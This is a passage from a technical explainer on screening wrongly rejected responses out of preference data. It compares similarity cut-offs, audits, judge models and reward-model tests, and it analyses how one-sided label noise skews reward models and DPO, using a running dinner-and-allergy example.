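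- A percentile keeps a set share of the candidates for each context, such as the 25% least similar to the gold answer.

We can compare the three using the invented vectors from the dinner example, plus (5, 2) for the chicken curry and (3, 3) for the request.

| Text | Similarity to the chickpea curry | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Chickpea curry (gold answer) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cashew curry | 0.98 | 0.95 |
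| Chicken curry | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Lentil soup | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Router instructions | 0.00 | −0.14 |

All three cut-offs keep the soup. A fixed cut-off of 0.92 drops both harmful curries, as does a percentile cut-off that keeps the least similar half. A relative cut-off at 95% of the gold answer's 0.99, or 0.94, drops only the cashew curry. Stricter settings don't help, because a fixed cut-off low enough to remove the soup also removes both curries and leaves only the router instructions.

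A percentile cut-off drops the same number of candidates for every prompt, however many are valid. If a builder samples 32 responses and keeps 8, a prompt with 32 valid responses still produces 8 false negatives, and a prompt with no valid responses loses 24 real failures. A relative cut-off depends on the gold answer's own score, so it can drop good hard negatives when the gold answer is terse and matches the request poorly.

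The effect of a fixed similarity threshold depends on the encoder. In *MoganColBERT-TR*, a paper on a family of Turkish search models, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) report that the cosine similarity between two random sentences was 0.98 with the original language model and 0.09 after the first round of training as an embedding model. A threshold of 0.95 would drop almost every pair with the original model's embeddings, but few pairs other than near-copies with the later ones. Anyone who copies a threshold from a paper therefore needs to use the same encoder or set the threshold again.

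Encoders also may not receive the end of a long text. In *SkillRouter*, the encoder receives at most the first 2,500 characters of a skill's main text, while the median text has 704 words, or roughly 4,000 characters. If a builder embeds a long meal plan with such a limit, nuts in the last recipe don't affect its similarity score.

### Results from Self-Contrast

Self-Contrast, by Liu and colleagues, is the main test of this filter on preference data. Its experiments used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, so only the comparisons are still useful today, not the scores. Liu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the gold answers, then sampled 32 responses from it for each prompt. They used the encoder UAE-Large-V1 to compute embeddings. For UltraChat and Nectar, two sets of general conversations, they kept the 25% of responses least similar to the gold answer, or 8 of the 32. For HH-RLHF,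 a set about helpfulness and harmlessness, they kept 75%. They then ran DPO with the gold answer as the chosen response.

For the first two datasets, the table gives scores on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers from 1 to 10. For HH-RLHF, it gives the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the trained model's response above the gold answer.

| Source of the rejected responses | UltraChat | Nectar | HH-RLHF |
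|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| Existing preference data (standard DPO) | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| One random sample (SPIN) | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| One filtered sample | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Eight filtered samples | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Sixteen filtered samples, from 64 | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

SPIN, an earlier method, also takes rejected responses from the model's own samples but doesn't filter them. It normally runs for several rounds, but Liu and colleagues ran only one. Their run is a weak version of SPIN but a good control for the filter, because the filter is almost the only difference between it and the version with one filtered sample. When another model rated open-ended answers, filtering added 0.20 points on UltraChat, 0.22 on Nectar and 3.7 percentage points on HH-RLHF. It made no clear difference on six tests of knowledge and reasoning,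 where the average moved from 59.1 to 58.9 with UltraChat and from 63.3 to 63.4 with Nectar.

The comparison with standard DPO is harder to interpret because the DPO baseline's rejected responses came from other models and, on UltraChat, its prompts also came from a different dataset.

Adding more rejected responses helped even without the filter, and with enough unfiltered samples, training also outperformed standard DPO. Each rejected response formed a separate pair with the gold answer, which avoids the problem with DMPO's averaged scores. The gains shrank as the number of rejected responses grew, which agrees with the limit in the formula above.

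Liu and colleagues also varied how many of the 32 samples the filter kept, from all of them down to the 2 least similar. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but the trained model did not keep improving, and its MT-Bench score fell when filtering was very strict. The least similar responses were more often wrong, but they were also more often irrelevant or easy to tell apart from the gold answer. Keeping 25% of the samples was a compromise between these effects. Liu and colleagues compared the settings on the same benchmarks they report, so the results may slightly overstate what a builder would get with a share chosen in advance.

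This experiment measured label accuracy with a reward model, Starling-RM-7B, rather than human raters. A rejected response counted as correctly labelled if it scored lower than the gold answer. This tests the order of the labels, not whether the rejected response is valid, so a pair with the lentil soup could count as accurate. Liu and colleagues also say the reward model's training data covered all three datasets. The model may have learned what their gold answers look like and scored other responses lower for being unfamiliar. Accuracy would then rise with dissimilarity even if validity didn't change.

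They also used the reward model directly to select rejected responses, picking at random among those that scored below the gold answer. This worked better than the similarity filter. The filter removes responses close to the gold answer whether they are good or bad, whereas the reward model could keep a close response that was worse than the gold answer.

### Ranking rejected responses by similarity

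In *HSCR*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train models to answer questions about medical images. To make rejected responses, they hide 70% of the image input, find the ten tokens in the answer that depend most on the image, and replace them with tokens that have little to do with the image. They then rank the rejected responses by similarity to the gold answer and keep three whose similarities differ by at least 0.1.

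The model then learns to prefer the gold answer to each rejected response, and the more similar of any two rejected responses to the less similar one. Using both comparisons with 2,000 examples raised accuracy on the yes/no questions in SLAKE, a medical image dataset, from 56.5% to 63.5%. Comparisons with the gold answer alone raised it to 57.8%, and comparisons among the rejected responses alone to 60.3%. Ranking the wrong answers therefore seems to help, though these figures don't show whether similarity ranks them better than another measure would.

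Similarity is a plausible measure of quality for these responses because they are damaged copies of one answer, and more damage usually makes a copy both less similar and less accurate. Similarity doesn't work for a mixture of edited copies and independent answers. The cashew curry, the soup and the router instructions have similarities of 0.98, 0.82 and 0, so the rule would keep all three. The resulting pairs would train the model to prefer the cashew curry to the soup, a label flip that could harm the daughter.

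### The retrieval filters behind the idea

Similarity filters are common in training search models. In *RzenEmbed*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model that searches text, images, videos and documents. In each training step, the model compares a query with its correct item and with the other items in the batch, the group of examples it processes together. The researchers exclude any of those other items from the loss for that query if its similarity to the correct item is above 0.95.

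The cut-off matters more here because a valid item that the filter misses can do more damage than it would if the loss weighted all negatives equally. The loss gives each negative $k$ for a query $q$ a weight of $e^{9\,\text{sim}(q,k)}$, so a negative with a similarity of 0.9 to the query gets about 1,300 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.1. Jian and colleagues tested individual design choices but didn't isolate the effect of the filter.

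They removed another group of false negatives without using similarity. One of their image datasets has only two categories, so in a batch drawn from it, about half of the supposed negatives have the correct label. Merging all the classification datasets put more categories in each batch, and the overall score rose from 65.7 to 66.3. When the builder knows why false negatives occur, combining the data differently can work better than filtering it afterwards.

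Yılmaz and colleagues combine three rules to select seven negatives from the 100 passages closest to each query:

1. They skip the ten closest passages, which are often relevant.
2. They drop any passage from the same document as the correct one. Their pipeline splits long documents, so another part of the same document often matches the query too.
3. They drop any passage with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

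They argue that skipping the ten closest passages is not enough, because some queries have more than ten relevant passages, and those may come from different documents. If fewer than seven passages survive, they add random ones from other documents to make up the difference. They also have a second model score each passage, and they track how often it ranks the correct passage above all seven negatives. If that share falls, it is an early sign that false negatives are getting through. People building preference data can track the same figure with a reward model, which requires scoring each response once.

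*SkillRouter* gives the most detailed count of what such filters remove. It chooses negatives by embedding similarity, keywords, category and at random, then applies three filters. The first drops any skill with the same name as a correct one. The second drops a skill if more than 60% of the trigrams (runs of three consecutive units of text) found in either text occur in both. The third applies the embedding similarity cut-off of 0.92.

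| Filter | Pairs removed | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 24,879 | 63.7% |
| Trigram overlap above 0.6 | 13,860 | 35.5% |
| Embedding similarity above 0.92 | 326 | 0.8% |

Together, the three filters removed 39,065 pairs, about 10% of the negatives. The embedding filter ran last, so it removed only duplicates that the other two had missed, and it would have caught more on its own. Still, simple text comparisons, which don't need an encoder, made nearly all the removals. With all three filters, the search model ranked a correct skill first for 65.3% of tasks, compared with 61.3% without them. That difference is about three of the 75 test tasks, and it doesn't show what the embedding filter contributed.

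These filters suit a public collection of skills because different people publish copies of the same skill, and a near-copy of a correct skill usually does the same job. In preference data, a near-copy is often an edit the builder made to break a constraint. Trigram overlap fails on such edits too. If the units are words, the chickpea curry has 21 different trigrams, and the cashew curry contains all of them plus five more. The overlap is 21/26 = 0.81, so the filter drops the cashew curry. The soup shares only the trigram "and serve with", so its overlap is 1/38 = 0.03 and the filter keeps it.

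### What similarity leaves out

The cashew example uses invented vectors, but real encoders make the same kind of mistake. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) studies whether embeddings can predict which political statements a person will agree with. It compares a statement that begins "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics" with a version that changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and with one that expresses the original view in other words. With Sentence-T5-XL, the reversed version was more similar to the original (0.87) than the reworded one was (0.82).

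GPT-4o wrote 875 sets of this kind from real people's statements. The table shows how often each encoder rated the agreeing version as more similar, and how often it ranked two naturally written statements in the same order as a person's ratings. Chance is 50% for both.

| Encoder | Natural statements | Reversed and reworded statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| E5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
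| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

Blair and colleagues explain the difference by splitting each embedding into a part that carries the writer's view and a part that carries everything else, such as topic and wording. Let $a$ be the original statement, $p$ the one that agrees and $n$ the reversed one. For embeddings of length 1,

$$\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n) = \Delta_{\text{view}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}$$

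where each $\Delta$ is the advantage that $p$ has over $n$ in that part. Cosine similarity gives both parts the same weight. If the view favours $p$ by 0.10 but the wording favours $n$ by 0.15, the total is −0.05, which is the difference in the example above. (The split into 0.10 and 0.15 is invented.) In natural text, people who share a view often use similar words, so the two parts tend to agree and cosine similarity looks more useful than it is. People approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than of the least similar fifth.

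GPT-4o wrote the reversed statements to make wording a misleading cue to meaning, so the low scores don't measure how often wording misleads in an ordinary dataset. They are a good guide to a dataset of edited gold answers, because the builder writes those in the same way. Sampled responses are closer to the natural statements, for which similarity is a weak but real signal.

Blair and colleagues retrained the encoder on such sets, and it then ranked the example correctly, though only by 0.81 to 0.79. A builder could train an encoder on dinners in the same way, but the usual filter embeds the two responses without the context, so the cashew curry has a similarity of 0.98 to the chickpea curry for every family. The cashew curry is a hard negative for this family and a false negative for a vegetarian family with no allergies. A similarity threshold has to treat the two cases alike, however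 good the encoder is. Embedding the context with each response would let the similarity vary between families, but the shared context would probably raise all the similarities, and the encoder would still have to connect cashews with the allergy.

Sandler (2026), in *Nearest but Not Dearest*, found the same limit in a service that recommends music from audio embeddings. Four professional curators judged the three closest tracks to each of 400 songs and rejected 458 of the 1,200 recommendations. The fault was in the sound, such as the tempo or mood, in 55% of the rejections, and in something the embedding doesn't measure, such as the wrong language, in 37%. One modern electro-funk song had a Christmas standard among its closest tracks, with a similarity of 0.79. Sandler concludes that cosine similarity predicts the curators' judgments poorly.

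Of the 1,149 closest tracks with a complete judgment, the curators accepted 691, or 60%. If a builder had dropped all 1,149 as probably valid, as the filter assumes, 40% of the removals would have been real failures. Each curator judged different songs, so the study doesn't show how much curators agree with one another. The results also concern audio, where a similarity of 0.79 may mean something different than it does for text.

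The company then added database rules for language, season and similar facts, and retrained part of the embedding on the curators' judgments. The rejection rate fell from 38.2% to 28.8%. Rejections of the kinds the rules could address accounted for 4.1 points of the 9.3-point drop. The rules took days to build, while the retraining took weeks. The curators knew about the changes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. For the dinner data, the equivalent of a language rule is a check for meat and nuts.

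### Calibrating a cut-off on audited pairs

Because the right cut-off depends on the encoder and the data, the builder can set it on the audit sample, where raters have already decided which rejected responses are valid. The builder measures how similar each audited response is to its gold answer, sorts the pairs from most to least similar, and counts the pairs each cut-off would remove. The table continues the earlier example of 24 false negatives among 200 pairs, again with invented numbers.

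| Most similar pairs dropped | False negatives removed | Real failures lost | False negatives left | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 200 | 12.0% |
| 25 | 7 | 18 | 17 of 175 | 9.7% |
| 50 | 14 | 36 | 10 of 150 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 4 of 100 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 23 | 127 | 1 of 50 | 2.0% |

Dropping the 50 most similar pairs nearly halves the rate of false negatives. It removes 14 of them, while dropping 50 pairs at random would remove about 6, so the similarity score is informative. But the other 36 dropped pairs were correctly labelled, and they had the rejected responses most similar to the gold answer of any correctly labelled pairs. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, the same cut-off would remove about 3,500 false negatives and 9,000 correctly labelled pairs, and leave 2,500 false negatives.

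Stricter cut-offs keep lowering the rate, but they discard more real failures for each false negative removed. Going from 50 dropped pairs to 100 removes 6 more false negatives and loses 44 more real failures. The table doesn't show when the trained model gets worse. In Self-Contrast, the MT-Bench score fell while the labels were still becoming more accurate, so the builder should train a model at each of a few cut-offs and compare their test results.

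With 10 false negatives in 150 pairs, the estimated rate is 6.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3.7% to 11.8%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the builder picked the cut-off on the same sample. As with a tuned judge, the builder needs to audit a fresh sample of the surviving pairs.

Setting a separate threshold for each source of rejected responses can avoid much of the loss of correctly labelled pairs. Suppose the 50 most similar pairs consist of 30 edited gold answers, all of them real failures, and 20 responses sampled from a model, of which 14 are valid. Applying the cut-off only to the sampled responses removes the same 14 false negatives but loses 6 real failures instead of 36. False negatives then make up 5.6% of the remaining 180 pairs, a lower rate than when the cut-off applies to all pairs, because more correctly labelled pairs stay in the set. For edited answers,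 checking that the edit broke the intended constraint works better than filtering by similarity.

### Sending similar pairs to a judge

The builder can also use the cut-off to choose which pairs to send to a judge model. This keeps most of the hard negatives and takes far fewer judge calls than checking every pair. The next table scales the example up to 1,000 pairs with 120 false negatives. It uses the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of valid responses and 10% of wrong ones.

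| Treatment | Judge calls | False negatives removed | Real failures lost | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 250 most similar pairs | 0 | 70 | 180 | 6.7% |
| Judge the 250 most similar pairs | 250 | 63 | 18 | 6.2% |
| Judge all 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 108 | 88 | 1.5% |

Having a judge check the most similar quarter of pairs leaves about the same rate of valid rejected responses as deleting that quarter, and loses a tenth as many real failures. The judge may do worse on these pairs than on average, because faults are harder to spot in near-copies. If it accepted 30% of the wrong responses in this quarter, the builder would lose 54 real failures, compared with 180 from deleting the whole quarter.

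Judging only the similar pairs leaves 57 false negatives in the data. The judge mislabels seven of them, and the other 50 fall below the cut-off, so they are never judged. Those 50 probably include valid answers that take a different approach, like the soup. If the budget allows more calls, the builder should use them on dissimilar pairs from requests with many possible answers, because more of those responses will be valid.

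Deleting similar candidates without a judge is reasonable when the candidates are independent samples, correct answers to the task closely resemble one another, and each prompt has many candidates. Self-Contrast could discard 24 of 32 responses because the remaining 8 were enough. When a context has only two or three candidates and some of them are edits, deletion can remove the only pair that would have taught the model about the allergy. In that case, the builder should send the similar pairs to a judge, or skip the similarity filter and check the constraints directly.

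## What wrongly rejected responses do to a reward model

Every screen leaves some valid responses labeled as rejected. Their effect on a reward model depends on how many there are and whether the label errors cancel out. The model's scores become less decisive if the errors cancel out, but if the errors always penalize valid alternatives, they change what the scores measure.

### When annotators settle ties by coin toss

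Suppose 20% of the pairs are ties that annotators label by coin toss, and 95% of the labels on the other pairs are correct. If the reward model can't distinguish the ties from the other pairs, the response it should score higher is labeled as preferred 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time.

Take a group of pairs to which the model gives the same margin $m$, and let $p$ be the share in which the label agrees with the model's ranking. The average Bradley-Terry loss and its slope are

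$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m) - p$$

The loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the agreement rate. This margin is 2.94 at 95% agreement and 1.82 at 86%.

The coin tosses therefore reduce the model's margin by 38%, but the margin stays positive, so the model still ranks the chickpea curry above the cashew curry. A model that can recognise ties does better because it can give them a margin near 0 and keep a margin of 2.94 for the other pairs. A large model that sees each pair several times might instead memorise which response won each toss. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models trained on noisy preferences tend to memorise the errors.

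### When the gold answer always wins

In constructed data the gold answer is always the chosen response, so no label contradicts another and $p$ is 1. The slope of the loss is then $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative at every margin, so widening the margin always lowers it.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, prove a similar result for two losses that use graded labels such as "slightly better". If a model places every training example in the right grade, multiplying its scores and the cut-offs between grades by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite values minimize it. In practice, a short training run or a penalty on large parameters limits how large they grow.

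When the rejected dinner is as good as the gold one, the reward model can lower its loss only by using some other difference between them, such as length, style or which model wrote the text. Wide margins on these pairs can do harm because they reflect that difference instead of validity.

A toy reward model with two features shows the effect. Let $v$ be 1 if a dinner breaks none of the user's constraints and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 if the text reads like the gold answers and 0 otherwise. The score is $r = a\,v + b\,g$, and training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. Every rejected response is a sample that doesn't read like a gold answer, and 12% of them are valid, as in the audit example. The loss is

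$$L(a,b) = -0.88\log\sigma(a+b) - 0.12\log\sigma(b)$$

The real failures raise both weights equally, while the false negatives raise only $b$, so $b$ grows faster. If both weights start at 0 and training uses very small steps, $b$ is about 1.9 when $a$ reaches 1.5, and about 2.8 when $a$ reaches 2. The gap keeps widening because the real failures soon have large margins and little influence on training, while the false negatives still have smaller margins and keep more of their influence. When $a$ is 2, the scores are as follows.

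| Response | Breaks no constraint | Reads like a gold answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickpea curry | Yes | Yes | 4.8 |
| Cashew curry, edited from the gold answer | No | Yes | 2.8 |
| Lentil soup, sampled from a model | Yes | No | 2.0 |
| Peanut noodles, sampled from a model | No | No | 0 |

The reward model now scores a dinner that could harm the daughter above one that is safe for her. Yet if the builder tests it on held-out pairs made the same way, with the gold answer as chosen and a sample as rejected, its accuracy is 100%. A better model that scored all valid dinners equally would match the label only half the time on the 12% of pairs with a valid rejected response, so its accuracy would be 94%. The worse model gets the higher accuracy because the test pairs have the same labelling error as the training data.

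More data of the same kind doesn't correct this one-sided noise. Neural networks often tolerate many random label errors, but standard training doesn't remove errors that run in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar bias in human raters, whose condition when rating can skew their judgments. In one of its illustrations, a bias moves the share of raters who prefer a response from 50% to 53%. A model that fitted this exactly would shift its margin by $\log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12$. If the share moved to 100%, as it does for the gold answer in constructed data, the margin would have no upper limit.

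Adding pairs in which both responses read like gold answers counters the effect. In the toy model, the margin between the chickpea curry and the cashew curry is just $a$, so training on that pair raises only the weight on validity. This is another reason to mix edited answers with sampled ones.

Real reward models respond to the source of a text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) compared how reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked text from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. Those trained on preference data that included responses from Tulu, an open model family, also favoured Tulu's text more. The preference was slight, but the reward models had evidently learned to recognise signs of authorship, which a one-sided dataset could reinforce.

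### Experiments with random label errors

Most experiments inject random errors, so they test the coin-toss case. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators graded each comparison from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of the grades with random ones and trained with one of their graded losses, so the results may not carry over exactly to the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks. *RewardBench* (2024) measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. RM-Bench is similar but focuses more on subtle errors and style.

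| Labels replaced with random grades | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Accuracy declines slowly at first, partly because a random grade often preserves the original preference. When half the grades are random, about 21% of the original preferences are reversed and another 7% become ties.

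The researchers also tested what they call systematic noise, which moved each affected grade one step. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every grade. However, the steps were equally likely to go up or down, and a single step can't reverse a preference between two responses. This noise is therefore more like careless grading than like a pipeline that always rejects valid alternatives. The spread of about 0.04 also suggests how much accuracy varies between runs, so the fall to 0.804 with 25% random grades could be partly chance.

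*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the benefit of a reward model grows with its training data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human preferences and labelled 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were then trained on these labels. In the noisy version, the researchers drew each label at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

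A third of the labels are wrong, but the errors fall mostly on pairs with similar scores. If the large model scores two responses 3 points apart, the formula reverses their label 5% of the time. If they are 0.2 points apart, it does so 45% of the time, but the reversal matters little because the responses are nearly tied. Even with these errors, the benefit grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this curve explained 95.1% of the variation with noisy labels and 99.2% with clean ones. These percentages show how closely the benefit followed the curve, but they don't measure how much of the benefit was lost to noise.

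Both studies use random noise. Neither tests a dataset in which valid responses are always rejected, so their reassuring results don't apply to one-sided noise.

### Errors concentrated on close pairs

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested random errors and errors aimed at particular pairs. He trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and repeated each setting three or five times.

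With random swaps, the margin shrank much faster than accuracy. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5. According to a curve fitted to the results, its margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped. This agrees with the derivation for ties, since labeling 20% of pairs by coin toss reverses 10% of labels. Gemma's margin halved only at 32.6%. If a model matched the label frequencies exactly, its margin would halve by 25%, so other factors, perhaps the single pass of training, must also have affected Gemma's margins.

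Swapping 30% of the labels also raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29, a change that accuracy did not show. When Wu swapped half the labels, which leaves no information about preference, the model ordered responses partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

For the targeted test, Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with either the largest or the smallest margins. Reversing the largest-margin pairs left most of the signal intact. Reversing the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models, and DeBERTa then ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, compared with 44% after reversing a random half of the dataset.

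This seems to conflict with the results of Aouad and colleagues, whose errors also fell on close pairs. The results probably differ because they drew labels at random, so many close pairs kept the right label, while Wu reversed every label in the group. A model learns the wrong preference from consistently reversed labels but almost nothing from random ones. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because Wu's reversals of clear pairs were equally consistent and did less harm. Perhaps too few correct pairs were left for the model to learn the subtle cues that decide close pairs.

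Wu's swaps are the closest available evidence on false negatives, which also occur where two responses are close in quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also reports that label errors are more common on ambiguous prompts, and gives estimates for public datasets that range from minor to nearly 50%. But Wu's swaps don't reproduce the gold-answer case, because they didn't consistently favour one source or style of text. A direct test would use prompts with several confirmed answers, designate one as the gold answer, and add growing numbers of the others as rejected responses. Labelling the same pairs at random in a second dataset would show how much of the damage comes from the errors all favouring the gold answer.

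### Scoring several correct answers

A builder can detect the harm with a test whose prompts each have more than one correct answer. *RewardBench 2* includes one, called Ties, with 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should score the seven about equally and well above the rest.

The Ties score is a weighted combination of two criteria:

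1. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.
2. The gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

If $C$ is the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, a strict reading of the second criterion is

$$\min_{y\in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y\in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y\in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y\in C} r(x,y)$$

Suppose a reward model gives the chickpea curry 4.0, the soup 3.2 and the cashew curry 1.5, and the other wrong dinners score lower. The lowest correct score is 1.7 above the highest wrong score, and the two correct scores are 0.8 apart, so the model meets both criteria. If it scores the soup at 1.8 instead, those gaps become 0.3 and 2.2, and it meets only the first criterion. The toy model fails both because it scores the cashew curry above the soup.

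Ties scores varied more among the best reward models in the 2025 results than a single average suggests. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on Ties. A 70-billion-parameter judge model that ranked third overall had the highest Ties score in that group, 90.6. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model scored 96.6 at recognising on-topic answers but 67.4 on Ties.

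Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two preference datasets, separately and together. The Tulu data has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, with responses from many models, and the Skywork data has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The table gives the Ties scores of the runs with the best overall average.

| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
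| Tulu 3 8B, before preference training | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Combining the datasets helped every time, possibly because an accidental difference between chosen and rejected responses in one dataset is absent from the other, so the model can rely on it less. The larger size of the combined set could also explain the improvement. With 102 prompts, differences of a few points could be chance.

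Longer training had mixed effects on how well reward models recognised ties. With a high learning rate, Ties scores for the Tulu-based model fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three, as one would expect if the model kept widening margins that should stay near 0. With lower learning rates the scores rose, in one case from 51.7 to 58.2.

Not all studies that use the benchmark include ties. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) covers them as one of six categories, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves them out because they don't fit its evaluation, which reduces the benchmark to 1,763 prompts. A published average may therefore not reflect performance on ties. According to Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, some Ties prompts have more than 20 answers, so its code has a judge model rate each one separately. Malik and colleagues found that judge models tend to give several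 responses the same rating. This can make correct answers look well matched, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell them apart from subtly wrong ones.

### Testing on the builder's own contexts

A question about rainbow colours doesn't involve constraints such as a user's nut allergy. A reward model could do well on Ties and still mark down every dinner that isn't a curry, so the builder also needs a test from the same kind of data as the training set. The audit provides examples for this test, because people have already confirmed that some rejected responses are valid. For each of perhaps 100 contexts that are absent from the training data, the builder can collect three or four confirmed good answers and as many confirmed failures, then apply the two criteria above.

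Some of the failures should read like gold answers, and some of the good answers should come from the same source as the rejected responses. Without both, a reward model can still pass the test by recognising the source. The failures should also include mistakes that models make without being told to. In another part of *RewardBench 2*, reward models were worse at detecting factual errors in ordinary responses than in responses from models instructed to make subtle errors.

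Another check is to score the same responses with a different user's context. For a vegetarian family without allergies, the cashew curry's score should rise to nearly match the chickpea curry's. If the gap stays the same, the allergy isn't affecting the reward model's scores. It also helps to track the correlation between score and length, though a rise doesn't prove there are false negatives, since Wu also saw a rise with random swaps.

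A builder who can train two reward models can compare screened and unscreened data directly. The builder trains one model on screened pairs and the other on the same number of unscreened pairs, then evaluates both on the new test. Wu could reliably detect random swaps of 20% of labels by comparing a single model with one trained on clean data, although ordinary accuracy had fallen by only 2.5 points.

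Reading examples remains useful throughout. Wu recounts how a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed for months. People found it only by inspecting the data, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### From the reward model to the language model

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them, so an error affects responses that never appeared in the preference data. The relation between reward and probability that DPO uses also gives the best possible outcome of this training. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

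$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model suggests the chickpea curry, the cashew curry and the soup equally often. With the toy model's scores and $\beta = 1$, the trained model would suggest the chickpea curry 16 times as often as the soup, and the cashew curry about twice as often as the soup. If the reward model had scored the two safe dinners alike, the trained model would still suggest them equally often.

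Smaller values of $\beta$ amplify the error. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their reinforcement learning runs. At that value, the 0.12 margin shift from a 53% preference would make one of two equally good answers 11 times as common as the other. Actual training stops well short of that ratio but moves toward it.

The experiments measure the effect on accuracy better than on variety. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on clean labels as the judge. That model's picks scored 0.335 points higher than random ones. The picks of a model trained with half the labels swapped scored about the same as random ones. But the scores that model gave its own picks kept rising as it chose from more responses, so a builder who watched only those scores would believe that training was working.

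Malik and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning on a language model with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. The language model's average was 54.1 before this training. Nine reward models from the same model family, trained with the same prompts as the language model, raised it to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Three reward models made deliberately poor by training on data with flipped preferences led to averages of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The reward model that led to 38.0 had a benchmark score of 6.1, far below chance, so it had largely learned the preferences in reverse.

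Moderate flaws in a reward model seem to do little harm on such tasks. The training setting with a Ties score of 31.1 produced a language model that scored 60.2, as good as the others. But these tasks mostly check whether a response is correct or follows instructions, so a language model's score would not fall if it started suggesting only curry for dinner.

Malik and colleagues designed the second Ties criterion with this loss in mind, so that the incentive to be correct outweighs the incentive to favour one correct answer over another. Neither they nor Wu measured whether language models trained with low-scoring reward models give less varied answers. A builder can measure this by sampling 50 dinners for each test family before and after reinforcement learning, and counting the different dishes that meet the family's constraints. Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers even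 with a sound reward model, so the builder also needs to compare the counts with those from a language model trained with the reward model from the screened data.

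## What wrongly rejected responses do to direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so a wrongly rejected response affects the language model directly. If the chosen response is a chickpea curry and the wrongly rejected one is a lentil soup, training on the pair makes the model less likely to write the soup, relative to the curry. How strongly the pair affects the model depends on how far the model has already separated the two responses.

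### How much influence a false negative has

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ that DPO gives each pair is largest when the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues kept this weight because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. The drawback is that pairs the model can't learn keep their weight.

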